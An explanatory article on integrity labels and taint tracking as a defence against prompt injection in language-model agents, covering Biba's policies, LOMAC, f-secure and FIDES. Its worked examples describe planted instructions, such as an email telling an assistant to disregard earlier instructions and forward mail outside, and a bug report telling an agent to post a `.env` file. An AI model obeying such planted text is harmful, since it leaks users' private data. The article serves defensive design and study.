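# Integrity labels and taint tracking in language-model agents

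## What is an integrity label, and why would an agent need one?

An integrity label is a mark on a piece of data that records how trustworthy its sources are. Software that keeps such labels passes them on whenever it copies, merges or transforms data, so a result made partly from untrusted material is also labeled untrusted. Security researchers call this lowered label taint, and they call following its spread taint tracking. The idea dates from operating-system research of the 1970s, and researchers have recently applied it to agents. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose and make tool calls and feeds each result back to the model. A tool call is a request by the model to run a function, such as reading mail or sending a message, which the surrounding software carries out. Agents read text written by strangers while holding their users' authority to act, so anyone who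 can place text in front of the model can try to make the agent use that authority for their own purposes.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft paper that introduced the FIDES agent design, describes the loop at the centre of most agents. The software gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model responds with either an answer in ordinary language or a structured request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation history and queries the model again with the whole history. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer.

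In this arrangement, the software carries out every action on the model's behalf and can block any of them. Before each query, the software also joins the entire history into a single string. This string is the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. It contains the developer's rules, the user's wishes and the contents of a stranger's web page side by side.

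In an example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project's progress and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. When the agent calls its mail-reading tool, the planted text enters the context with the other emails, and on the next pass the model may call the mail-sending tool to forward that message to the attacker. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in data an agent reads so that the model obeys it as an instruction. The attacker has not broken into anything, the tool call is well formed, and the agent has permission to send mail.

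Attackers have started to use the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, which sells email protection, analysed phishing emails containing a lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The hidden text could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

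### One stream of text

Older systems had the same trouble with sending commands and data over one channel. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, where callers could whistle control tones down the line until engineers moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command.

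In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such cure. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, or train the model to prioritize instructions outside the markers, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying mechanism doesn't make. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

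Experiments support this. Model developers wrap each part of the context in a tag that gives its role, such as user request or tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of models processing identical web text inside different role tags. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only how the tags affected those states. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed. The classifiers identified text that sounded like a user's request as a user's request, even when it was tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. Training does help, since most of the 2025 models in one of their agent tests ignored nearly all plain injections.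 But the paper also cites work in which human testers routinely succeeded in attacking models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the difficulty into a theorem. Let an observer see one internal representation and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate any guesser can reach is

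P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of representations differ: 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Perfect recovery of the source therefore needs distributions with no overlap. At the input layer they must overlap, because the word "send" becomes the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context has already altered the vectors, the authors assume the overlap and do not prove it, and the preprint has not been through peer review. It is better read as a precise statement of what a model would have to achieve than as proof that no model can.

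Some researchers are working on models that come closer. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tested models trained to receive system instructions, user input and their own responses as separate streams. On nearly every injection benchmark, attacks succeeded less often against these models than against the same models trained on a single stream. The models were small, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and some attacks still succeeded. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

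### Labels and the policy check

Integrity labels are used in systems where something outside the model authorises the tool calls. The theorem of Pant and colleagues does not cover such systems. The software labels each piece of data by its source when it arrives, so the user's request is trusted and an email from outside is not. When the model produces an output, the software labels it based on everything in the context, because nobody can reliably tell which sentences shaped the output. Then, before a tool call runs, ordinary code performs a policy check, which tests whether the labels involved permit the call. A typical policy in Costa and colleagues allows an action with consequences only if the request for it is trusted.

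In the email example, the attacker's message makes the context untrusted, so the request to send mail to the outside address is also untrusted, and the check refuses it. It does so however the planted sentence is worded and whether or not the model spots it. David C passes on a plain version of the principle from an online exchange between two developers, which is that a model that processes a party's information should keep only that party's privileges.

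The same check also blocks the message to the manager, because that request came from a context containing the attacker's email too. Both messages have the same label, so the software cannot use it to distinguish the wanted message from the unwanted one. Labels therefore keep a simple agent safe here, but also prevent it from completing the task.

Integrity is easy to confuse with confidentiality, which many of the same systems track with a second label. Integrity concerns who may have influenced data, and confidentiality concerns who may see it. A company database can be confidential and trusted, and a public web page is neither. The attack on the mailbox violates both integrity and confidentiality, because a stranger's text causes the agent to send a private message outside the company. A confidentiality policy alone would block that leak, because the attacker is not authorised to read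 the mail. But it would not stop the injection if the planted sentence instead told the agent to send the manager a false progress report, because the manager is allowed to read everything in it.

An integrity label also doesn't show whether the data is true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record what agents do, separates what influenced an outcome from what supports it, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. An email from a stranger is untrusted even if it is accurate, and a colleague's honest mistake may still carry a trusted label when it reaches the summary.

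### Putting labels in order

With two labels, trusted ranks above untrusted, and derived data takes the lowest label among its inputs. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, identifies this as the low-water-mark policy that Kenneth Biba set out in the 1970s.

A finer scale labels each piece of data with the set of people who may have written to it. If A and B may have written one document, and B and C another, then any of the three may have shaped a text that draws on both:

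{A, B} ∪ {B, C} = {A, B, C}.

More possible writers means less assurance, so if one set contains another, the larger set is the lower label. The order is partial because some labels can't be compared. For example, neither {A, B} nor {B, C} contains the other, so neither is lower. "The lowest label among the inputs" therefore means the highest label that is no higher than any of the inputs, which for these two documents is {A, B, C}. Mathematicians call this the meet and write it ⊓. When every pair of labels can be compared, as with trusted and untrusted, the meet is the minimum.

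Confidentiality labels change in the opposite direction when they list authorised readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text made from both. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a design for agents that keep data from one request to the next, put the two rules into one formula. For data with confidentiality c and integrity i,

(c₁, i₁) combined with (c₂, i₂) gives (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂),

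where ⊔, the join, is the lowest label that is no lower than either input. The result is at least as secret as each input and no more trusted than either. Costa and colleagues draw the integrity order upside down, with trusted at the bottom, and therefore call the same operation a join. Only the drawing differs.

The policy check then compares the label on a request and its arguments with the tool's minimum integrity level, and the call goes ahead only if the label is at or above that level. If the administrator of the mail agent lets only the user and the manager influence outgoing mail, a request with the possible writers {user} passes, but one with {user, outside sender} fails, however small the outsider's contribution was.

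Labels of this kind are monotone, meaning that further processing can keep or lower a label but never raise it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) states this for the label L of an agent's whole run. When a result with label a enters the context, L becomes L ⊓ a, which is at or below the previous value. Because the set of labels is finite, L can fall only a finite number of times. Nothing in the ordinary course of the run raises it again. Kravchenko and colleagues consider this the main practical complaint against such systems, since one careless read can leave an agent unable to act for the rest of its task.

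A model that has read a suspicious email should not be able to declare it harmless and restore its label, because the attacker can write the email to influence that verdict. In Girrens and Wang's design, a summary of an untrusted email is therefore also untrusted, and in *SafeFlow* (2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, no explanation that a model generates can clear a taint. A label rises only through endorsement, a deliberate step that follows a stated rule or a person's decision.

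### Splitting the model in two

If the agent loses its authority by reading the email, one remedy is to have a different model read it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this before the label-based designs for agents appeared. A planning model, which Willison calls the "privileged LLM", takes the user's request, decides which tools to call and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, has no tools and only returns values. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs between them.

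In the email example, the planning model requests the recent emails. The controller fetches them, stores them in a variable and returns only the variable's name to the planning model. When the planning model requests a summary of that variable, the controller runs the quarantined model on the actual text and stores the summary in a second variable. The planning model then instructs the controller to send the second variable to the manager, and the controller fills in the content and sends it. The planted sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send mail. In the terms of *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), this is one use of information-flow control, in which the planning model keeps its own label because it never inspects the tainted result.

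Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model removes the protection. The attacker can still slant the summary, which the manager will read as the user's own work.

An attack can also succeed when both models work correctly. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the summary to whichever address the latest email gives for the project lead. The planning model makes the right plan and the quarantined model extracts the address correctly, but the address belongs to the attacker. Girrens and Wang describe the same problem with the bank account on an invoice, where the agent follows the user's intended steps and pays the wrong person without any planted instruction. The split between the models doesn't prevent this, because the bad value is stored in a variable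 that neither the planning model nor the controller examines. If the variable carries an integrity label, a policy check can require a trusted source for the recipient's address while accepting an untrusted one for the body of the message.

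## How does Biba's low-water-mark rule work?

Kenneth Biba worked out the rule at the MITRE Corporation, a contractor helping the US Air Force build a secure version of the time-sharing operating system Multics. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the revised edition of his report, addresses a gap in military computer security, which until then had dealt with who may read classified information but not who may change it. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Everyone should be able to read it because many unimportant programs use it, but hardly anyone should be able to alter it because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy level can't meet both needs, so Biba gave every file and program a second level, for integrity.

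Biba's report distinguishes direct sabotage, in which an attacker overwrites a program's data, from indirect sabotage, in which the attacker prepares bad data or code elsewhere and waits for the program to use it. Biba compares the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poison in food. Prompt injection is indirect sabotage, since the attacker only writes an email and the attack takes effect when the agent reads it.

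Biba's policies stop less trustworthy parties from corrupting a program that already behaves properly. Someone outside the system first has to establish that it does, for instance by verifying its code.

### Subjects, objects and levels

The model consists of subjects, which are active, like a running program that acts for a user, and objects, which are passive stores of information, like files. A subject observes an object when the object's contents can affect the subject's later state. It modifies an object when it changes what a later observer will find there. It invokes another subject when it requests a service from it. Running a program file counts as observation because the subject reads its instructions from the file.

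Every subject and object x has an integrity level i(x). In the MITRE report, a level combines a class (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, the same names used for secrecy classes) with a set of compartments such as logistics or budget control. The levels therefore form a partial order, like the sets of possible writers in the previous section.

Biba graded objects by how much damage tampering with them could do, which is different from grading data by its source. In Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity*, an object's level can stand for either the quality of its information, which may change, or the importance of the object, which does not. Agent designs use both meanings. The label on an email measures the quality of its information, and the minimum level that a tool requires measures the importance of what the tool can do.

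### The three rules

Under the low-water-mark policy, objects keep their levels and subjects can lose theirs.

- Writing: subject s may write object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).
- Reading: s may read any object o, and afterwards its level is min(i(s), i(o)).
- Invocation: subject s₁ may invoke subject s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁).

When two levels aren't comparable, min means their meet. A subject's level is the lowest level its reading has brought it to, which gives the rule its name. The writing rule is enough to prevent direct sabotage, but preventing indirect sabotage also requires the reading rule, because a program that has read bad data must lose the ability to pass it to higher levels.

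The invocation rule governs when one subject (an active party, such as a running program) may ask another for a service. Without it, a program that had lost the right to change a file could get a more privileged program to make the change. Biba treats invocation as a special case of modification, since being invoked changes a subject's state. Textbooks often call this rule the execute rule, as do the University of Illinois lecture slides *Integrity Policies* (2009), but that name can confuse invoking a subject with running a program file. The low-water-mark policy forbids a subject from invoking a higher-level one, but it lets a subject run a low-integrity program file, because running a file counts as reading it, and lowers the subject's level as a result.

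The rule allows ordinary calls that return an answer only between subjects at the same integrity level. The MITRE report models such a call as two invocations, one to make the request and one to return control, and notes that each subject then needs the right to invoke the other. That requires both i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁) and i(s₁) ≤ i(s₂). A subject can still hand work to a less trusted one and read the result from a file, but its own level then falls to that of the file.

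### The transfer-path theorem

Bad data can travel through many hands before it does harm. To cover such cases, Biba defines an information transfer path as a sequence of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and a sequence of subjects s₁, …, sₙ in which each subject sₖ reads oₖ and then writes oₖ₊₁. The theorem is that under the low-water-mark policy the last object on any such path is no higher than the first:

i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁).

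The proof can go by induction on the number of steps. Take a path with one step. Once s₁ has read o₁, its level is at most i(o₁), and any further reading can only lower it. When it writes o₂, the writing rule therefore gives

i(o₂) ≤ i(s₁) ≤ i(o₁).

Now suppose the theorem holds for every path of k steps, so that i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁), and add one more subject. After reading oₖ₊₁, the subject sₖ₊₁ has a level of at most i(oₖ₊₁), and it can write only at or below its own level. So

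i(oₖ₊₂) ≤ i(sₖ₊₁) ≤ i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁),

and the theorem holds for k + 1 steps as well.

The argument doesn't depend on what subjects do with the data, so it covers uninspected programs and paths of any length. It holds only if every access passes through the check and levels never rise along the way. Biba also assumes that each access finishes before the next begins, because otherwise a subject could write before a pending drop in its level took effect.

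The theorem covers reads and writes of objects. An invocation is not a step on a transfer path, so it has its own rule. A path also begins with an object, so the theorem doesn't protect against bad data that a subject makes up. Purdue University's *Integrity Protection*, a later set of lecture notes, treats this as the main difference between integrity and confidentiality. People can't leak a secret they never learned, but they can invent a false instruction without having read anything. Whoever gives a program a high integrity level therefore needs some other reason to trust it. The MITRE report acknowledges that its policies do little about accidental errors by privileged programs.

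### Why the order of accesses matters

Suppose a program s starts at level 3. It needs to write a configuration file A at level 3, write and read a project file B at level 2, and read a downloaded page C at level 1.

A program starts at level 3, and objects A, B and C are at levels 3, 2 and 1. If the program writes A, reads B, writes B and then reads C, everything succeeds. Reading B lowers the program to level 2, which is still high enough to write B, and reading C lowers it to level 1 after both writes are done. If it reads C first, it drops to level 1 at once and both writes fail. If it reads B first and then writes A, writes B and reads C, only the write to A fails.

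The program can attempt the four accesses in 24 orders, and all four succeed in 5 of them. For that to happen, it has to write A before it reads either file and write B before it reads C. Its final level is 1 in every case, because the minimum of 3, 2 and 1 doesn't depend on the order.

A programmer can take advantage of this by putting the important writes first, provided they don't depend on what the program reads later. Reordering can't help a program that updates the configuration file from the downloaded page, because that requires a flow from level 1 to level 3, which the policy exists to prevent.

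### Biba's other policies

The low-water mark was one of several policies in the report. The policies differ in what happens when the same level-3 program reads the level-1 page and then tries to write the level-3 configuration file.

| Policy | Reading C (level 1) | Then writing A (level 3) | What the policy takes for granted about the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | Succeeds; s falls to 1 | Fails | Bad input may corrupt it |
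| Low-water mark for objects | Succeeds; s falls to 1 | Succeeds; A falls to 1 | Bad input may corrupt it |
| Ring | Succeeds; s stays at 3 | Succeeds; A stays at 3 | It can judge its input |
| Strict integrity | Fails | Succeeds; A stays at 3 | Bad input may corrupt it |

In the object version, a subject may write to any object, and if the object's level is higher than the subject's, it drops to the subject's level. The configuration file can still be damaged, but its new label makes the damage visible. Biba thought this version was poorly suited to a real computer system, because careless programs would lower every subject and object to the lowest level that any subject had touched.

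Biba saw more use for a variant that leaves the ordinary levels alone and records a separate "corruption level" for each subject and object. Corruption levels fall in the same way as integrity levels do under the low-water-mark rule. The variant amounts to taint tracking without a policy check, so it blocks nothing, but administrators can consult the corruption levels to find out which data may be bad. The later Purdue University notes compare this audit policy to tainting in software security.

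The ring policy, named after the protection rings in the Multics hardware, fixes the level of every subject and object. A subject may read anything, but it may write or invoke only at or below its own level, so the program itself must validate what it reads. According to the same notes, Windows has worked this way since Vista, with four levels (Low, Medium, High and System) that reading and writing do not change. The policy is convenient, but the information-flow theorem does not hold under it. In the example, information passes from C at level 1 through the program to A at level 3. The University of Illinois slides state that the theorem still holds, but this path is a counterexample, and the MITRE report claims protection only against direct modification. The ring policy would be a poor choice for a language model, which prompt injection can mislead.

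Strict integrity also fixes the levels, but it restricts reading as well as writing. A subject may read an object only if i(s) ≤ i(o) and write one only if i(o) ≤ i(s). People usually shorten this to "no read down, no write up". Each step of a transfer path then satisfies i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(sₖ) ≤ i(oₖ), so the theorem follows without any record of what the subject read earlier. The policy mirrors the Bell–LaPadula model of secrecy, in which a subject may not read above its level or write below it.

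Biba recommended strict integrity for Multics because he judged that it gave the greatest practicable protection and was fairly easy to understand. He considered the low-water mark undesirable in practice because a program's permissions change as it runs. Young notes in *Modeling Integrity* that strict integrity is also the only one of Biba's three main policies that had much continuing influence. It is what people normally mean by "the Biba model". Agent designs that use the low-water mark have returned to a policy Biba advised against, probably because an agent under strict integrity could not open email from outside, and reading such email is often its job.

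### Levels that only fall

Biba objected that the low-water-mark rule lets a subject obstruct its own work, because reading lower-integrity data lowers the subject's level and can cut off its write access to a file it needs. The only recovery he saw was to restart the subject. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, calls this self-revocation and points out that programmers don't write applications to handle a sudden loss of write access. The integrity level of an agent's context falls in the same way as the agent reads lower-integrity data.

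Timothy Fraser of NAI Labs made the most thorough attempt to make the rule usable despite the drift. He announced a first, partly working version of his Linux module in *LOMAC v0.1* (1999) and described a fuller one in *LOMAC* (2001). Earlier projects had shown that operating systems could enforce such mandatory policies, but few people used them. Fraser suspected that the trouble of configuring them outweighed the benefit, so he wanted a system that ordinary users would hardly notice. In *LWM* (2000), a message to the TrustedBSD developers, he said he had put compatibility ahead of quality of protection. Under the low-water mark, users never have to choose a level, because the kernel works it out from what their programs read.

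LOMAC has two integrity levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files are high, and users' files, downloads and the network are low. File levels never change. A new process starts at the level of the process that created it and falls to low as soon as it reads a low file or receives anything from the network. From then on it can't modify high files or send signals to high processes, even if it runs as root, the Unix administrator account. LOMAC demotes every process that reads low data because it has no way to detect which ones an attacker has taken over.

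Most processes lose little by dropping to low integrity, because Fraser put the boundary between high and low roughly where Unix already separates root's files from everyone else's. An ordinary user's shell drops to low when it reads the user's settings and stays there, but it couldn't have changed the system files anyway. The administrator's shell reads its settings from a high directory and remains high. It can start a child process to read a low file, and only the child drops to low. The split between a planning model and a quarantined model relies on much the same idea.

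The drift broke things in early prototypes. Fraser often ran a Unix pipeline, which passes the output of one program to another, to send a list of processes from `ps` to the viewer `less`. When he ran it at the high level, `ps` read some low system information and its level fell. The pipe was still high, so `ps` could no longer write to it, and `less` showed an empty screen. Fraser fixed this by treating all the processes in a job as a single subject. The data could then flow, but when one process fell, every program in the job fell with it. The fix worked for commands typed at a shell but caused trouble for some scheduled jobs, and he later tried a version in which pipes have their own levels.

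Some programs have to carry data upwards, and for these LOMAC simply makes exceptions. Fraser lists four programs that it never demotes:

- `pump`, which changes network settings on instructions from a remote server;
- `syslogd`, which copies messages from low processes into the high system log;
- `sshd`, which lets administrators log in over the network;
- `lup`, with which an administrator can copy a downloaded file into the high part of the system, presumably after checking it.

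The last is an early form of certified upgrade, discussed in a later section. Each exception breaks the condition that levels never rise along a path. If an attacker takes over one of these programs while it runs at the high level, LOMAC won't stop the damage. The login program, `sshd`, reads commands from the network without losing its level and passes them to a shell through a high-level terminal, so the shell also stays high even though everything it receives came from outside. This is safe only if `sshd` correctly identifies who is typing.

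LOMAC also could not check changes that a process made to a file after mapping it into memory, because those changes required no further request to the kernel. The policy does not protect low processes from one another either, so a compromised server could still destroy users' files. Fraser had tried a version with three levels, which protected some of those files, but people had to run separate text editors for files at different levels, and he dropped it from the later prototype.

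LOMAC slowed ordinary use modestly. Building the Linux kernel took 278 seconds with LOMAC and 270 without, about 3% longer, although the worst of the small benchmarks slowed by 16%. There is little evidence that users wouldn't notice LOMAC. Fraser reports no formal study, only that he once reinstalled it on his chief scientist's workstation and forgot to tell him, and that the scientist used the machine lightly for 11 days without finding out.

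Later systems kept the falling levels and tried to make the failures less surprising. The Stony Brook University module tracks how information flows between processes, so it doesn't need Fraser's grouping by job. When opening a low file would leave a process unable to finish writing something higher, the module blocks the opening instead of the later write. The program then gets an ordinary "cannot open file" error, which it can probably handle. In those cases the policy amounts to strict integrity, and elsewhere it remains a low-water mark. FreeBSD's version of LOMAC instead lets an administrator attach a second label to a program file, so that the program starts at a lower level but can still go back up, according to the manual page *mac lomac.4*.

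Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, narrowed the exceptions. In their Linux system, a remote-login program can keep its high level when it receives network traffic, but its level still drops if it reads a low file or takes data from a low process. They needed only a small number of exceptions during a few months of use within their own group.

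Li and colleagues also gave a reason for tracking levels across a chain of programs. The Linux command `insmod` loads new code into the kernel, which both administrators and intruders may want to do. If an attacker takes over a file-transfer server, uses it to start a shell, and runs `insmod` from that shell, a check based only on the last program and its user account can't distinguish the attack from an administrator typing the command. In both cases, root is running `insmod`. Li and colleagues therefore summarize the whole chain of processes behind a request in one bit, high or low, which each new process inherits from its parent. The server fell to low when it first read from the network, so the shell and `insmod` start low too, and the kernel refuses to load the code. Biba's invocation rule would forbid a low subject from invoking a high one, whereas this scheme allows the call but gives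 the invoked program no more authority than its caller.

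## How does FIDES apply the rule to an agent's context?

An agent's context is much like a subject in Biba's model, because whatever enters it affects what the agent does next. A designer can keep untrusted text out of the context, as the strict integrity policy would, or let it in and lower the context's label, as the low-water mark policy would. An earlier system kept untrusted text out, while FIDES lets it in but gives the model ways to work without reading it.

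### Planning without untrusted text

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, short for "flow-secure", a system that splits an agent into a planner and an executor. The planner is a language model that writes one step at a time in a fixed format, giving the tool to run and its inputs. The executor is ordinary code that runs each step and can call a separate model to process text. Steps refer to earlier results by number, so the planner can write a step that sends the output of step 1 somewhere without receiving that output itself. A security monitor, also ordinary code, passes a result to the planner only if the result is trusted.

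In one FIDES example, a user asks the agent to read emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker, which contains an instruction to send all the budgets to an outside address. The monitor checks each email separately, so the planner receives the colleagues' figures but nothing from the attacker. If the monitor had checked the search result as a whole, it would have had to withhold all three emails, and the planner could not have decided whether to notify the manager. However, the filter would also hide a genuine budget from an outside supplier, however large, so the manager would not be notified about it.

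Labels stay with data as the agent processes it. When the agent appends an outside file of medical studies to the user's own clinical notes, the merged file takes the lower of the two labels. The planner can still have the executor send that file to a doctor, but it can't read the file, so an instruction hidden in the medical studies can't get into the plan.

Wu and colleagues state the goal as an equation. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of everything the agent could read, identical in all trusted information but different in the untrusted part. Then for every request q and every sequence of steps π,

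Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

The researchers prove that, in their formal model, an attacker who changes only untrusted text can't make any plan more or less likely. Costa and colleagues object that untrusted data can still affect plans indirectly in the working system. For instance, the planner writes a new step when one fails, and the contents of an untrusted file could cause a failure.

In a benchmark of planted instructions, no attack succeeded against f-secure with any of four models, while 67% of the stronger attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the researchers labeled every tool output in that test untrusted, so the planner never saw an attack. The model that processes text for the executor lacks this protection, and if a web page contains an instruction not to summarise it, the model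 may follow that instruction.

### One label for the whole conversation

FIDES stands for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. Costa and colleagues build it from a simpler design, the basic planner with taint tracking. They use "planner" to mean the code that keeps the conversation history and decides after each message whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. The context starts as trusted.

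1. A message arrives with a label ℓ. The developer's instructions and the user's request are normally trusted, and a tool result has the label of its sources.
2. The planner adds the message to the history and changes the context's label from L to L ⊓ ℓ, the lower of the two.
3. It sends the whole history to the model, and the model's response receives the label L.
4. If the response is a tool call, the call and all its arguments receive that label too.
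5. A policy check compares these labels with the tool's requirements. If the call passes, the software runs the tool and gives the result the lowest label among the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read.

The last rule means that a result can be untrusted even when it comes from a trusted database. If the agent has read an attacker's email, the attacker may have chosen which record the agent looks up.

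The response takes the label of the whole context because nobody can tell which messages shaped it. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a monitor that checks agents' actions from outside the agent, describes tracking individual values through a model as an open problem and objects that context labels taint much of what an agent produces. Its monitor instead records the values that the agent could have obtained from trusted sources. Costa and colleagues mention another method, proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues in 2024, in which software looks for the messages that influenced a response and then has the model rewrite the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only the label of those messages. FIDES could accommodate this method, but its designers left it out for simplicity.

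In Biba's terms, an agent that reads an outside email is a subject observing a low-integrity object, and the consequential tool call it then requests is an attempt to write to a high-integrity one. Reading the email lowers the context's label. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same comparison but describes the model's own integrity as dropping. That is less exact, because the model keeps nothing from one query to the next and can serve a new conversation at full integrity. Biba thought that a subject could recover its level only by being restarted, which for a basic FIDES agent means starting a new conversation.

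A restart is safe only if nothing untrusted carries over without its label. According to *MemLineage* (2026), a design for labeling agents' memory, FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. An agent might read an attacker's email, save a note about it, and read the note in a later run with no label showing where it came from. MemLineage therefore attaches the label to the saved note.

Stored data can also change labels in FIDES, unlike the files in Biba's low-water-mark policy, which keep their levels. Anything a tool writes takes the label of the tool's result. If the agent writes a file after reading the attacker's email, the file becomes untrusted, much as in Biba's low-water mark for objects. The file then lowers the label of any context it is later read into. An untrusted file becomes trusted if a trusted call replaces its entire contents with trusted data, since none of the old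 text remains.

### Who assigns the first labels

FIDES depends on the labels assigned to data when it first enters the system. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their threat model excludes malicious tool descriptions. A developer has to write rules for labeling the data that tools return.

These rules can be rough. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by several of the FIDES researchers, describes a rule that labels GitHub files and issues as untrusted if they come from public repositories and trusted if they come from private ones. The rule is simple to apply, but it means trusting everyone who can write to a private repository, along with any outside text they paste into it.

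The default label for an unlabeled tool matters as much. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the framework treats a tool as trusted if the developer forgets to label it, which would let an attacker's text through without lowering any label. But Microsoft's documentation for the framework says the default is untrusted. An untrusted default is much safer, because a forgotten label then blocks some legitimate calls, which the developer is likely to notice.

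### Two policies

Costa and colleagues set out two basic policies for tool calls, one for integrity and one for confidentiality.

The integrity policy applies to calls with consequences, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. Let c be the integrity label of the call, meaning the label of the context in which the model chose it, and let a₁, …, aₙ be the labels of its arguments. The call may run only if

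c ⊓ a₁ ⊓ … ⊓ aₙ = trusted,

so a single untrusted argument is enough to block it.

The confidentiality policy applies to calls that send data. It allows such a call only if everyone who will receive the data is permitted to read it.

This second policy can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not supposed to see them yet, has written to ask. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the readers

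{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the check stops it from replying to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out.

A developer can require both policies, which is the strictest choice, or combine them in other ways. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, lets tools that send data run if either policy is satisfied. If the context is trusted, the user presumably intended the disclosure, and otherwise the recipients could have read the data anyway. An agent with an untrusted context could still send the false progress report described in the first section.

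The FIDES researchers also loosened the integrity policy for their tests, so that it checks the label of the call but ignores the labels of the arguments. They applied this version to the tool that sends money. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the policy allows the payment even when the account number comes from a stranger's document. Requiring a trusted account number would stop the agent from paying a fraudulent invoice, but it would also stop it from paying a genuine one from a new supplier until somebody had confirmed the number.

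An example from Microsoft shows the two labels working together. An agent sorts bug reports that people post on a public GitHub page. One report contains a planted instruction to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and to post its contents as a comment.

| Step | Label of the new data | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the user's request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
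| It reads the bug report | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| It obeys the planted text and reads `.env` | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| It tries to post the contents as a comment | none | the check blocks the call, because the tool accepts only public data |

If the planted text had told the agent to change a file in the repository, the integrity label would have blocked the call instead, because the tool that writes files does not accept an untrusted context. The developer can set the framework to refuse such calls or to ask a person to approve them.

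The third row departs from the rule in the FIDES paper. The agent chose to read `.env` while its context was untrusted, so the paper's rule would label the result untrusted. In the framework, a label declared by the tool's author replaces the combined label. The context in the example was already untrusted, so this doesn't change it, but the label on the file's contents no longer shows that an attacker may have selected the file.

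### Hiding results in variables

Once a tool returns untrusted data, the basic planner can no longer take actions that require a trusted context. FIDES can avoid this by putting the result in a variable, an idea from Willison's two-model design. When a result arrives, the software checks whether adding it would lower the context's label. If so, it stores the result in a new variable and adds only the variable's name to the history. Otherwise, the model sees the result as usual.

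FIDES applies this test to each part of a structured result. If an email has a trusted date but an untrusted subject and body, the model receives the date and two variable names in place of the subject and body. The software builds each name from the tool's name, a counter and the field, as in `#read_emails_0.subject`, so the attacker cannot write an instruction into it.

The model can still do a lot with what remains visible. In one task, a user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, and add Alice to it. Anyone might have written the channel names and messages, so FIDES hides them all. The model requests the messages in each of the four channels, sees lists of variable names, and finds that the last list is empty. It then adds Alice to the channel whose name is in the fourth variable, without having read any of the names or messages.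 People who post messages can still influence its choice by changing how many there are, which a later section discusses.

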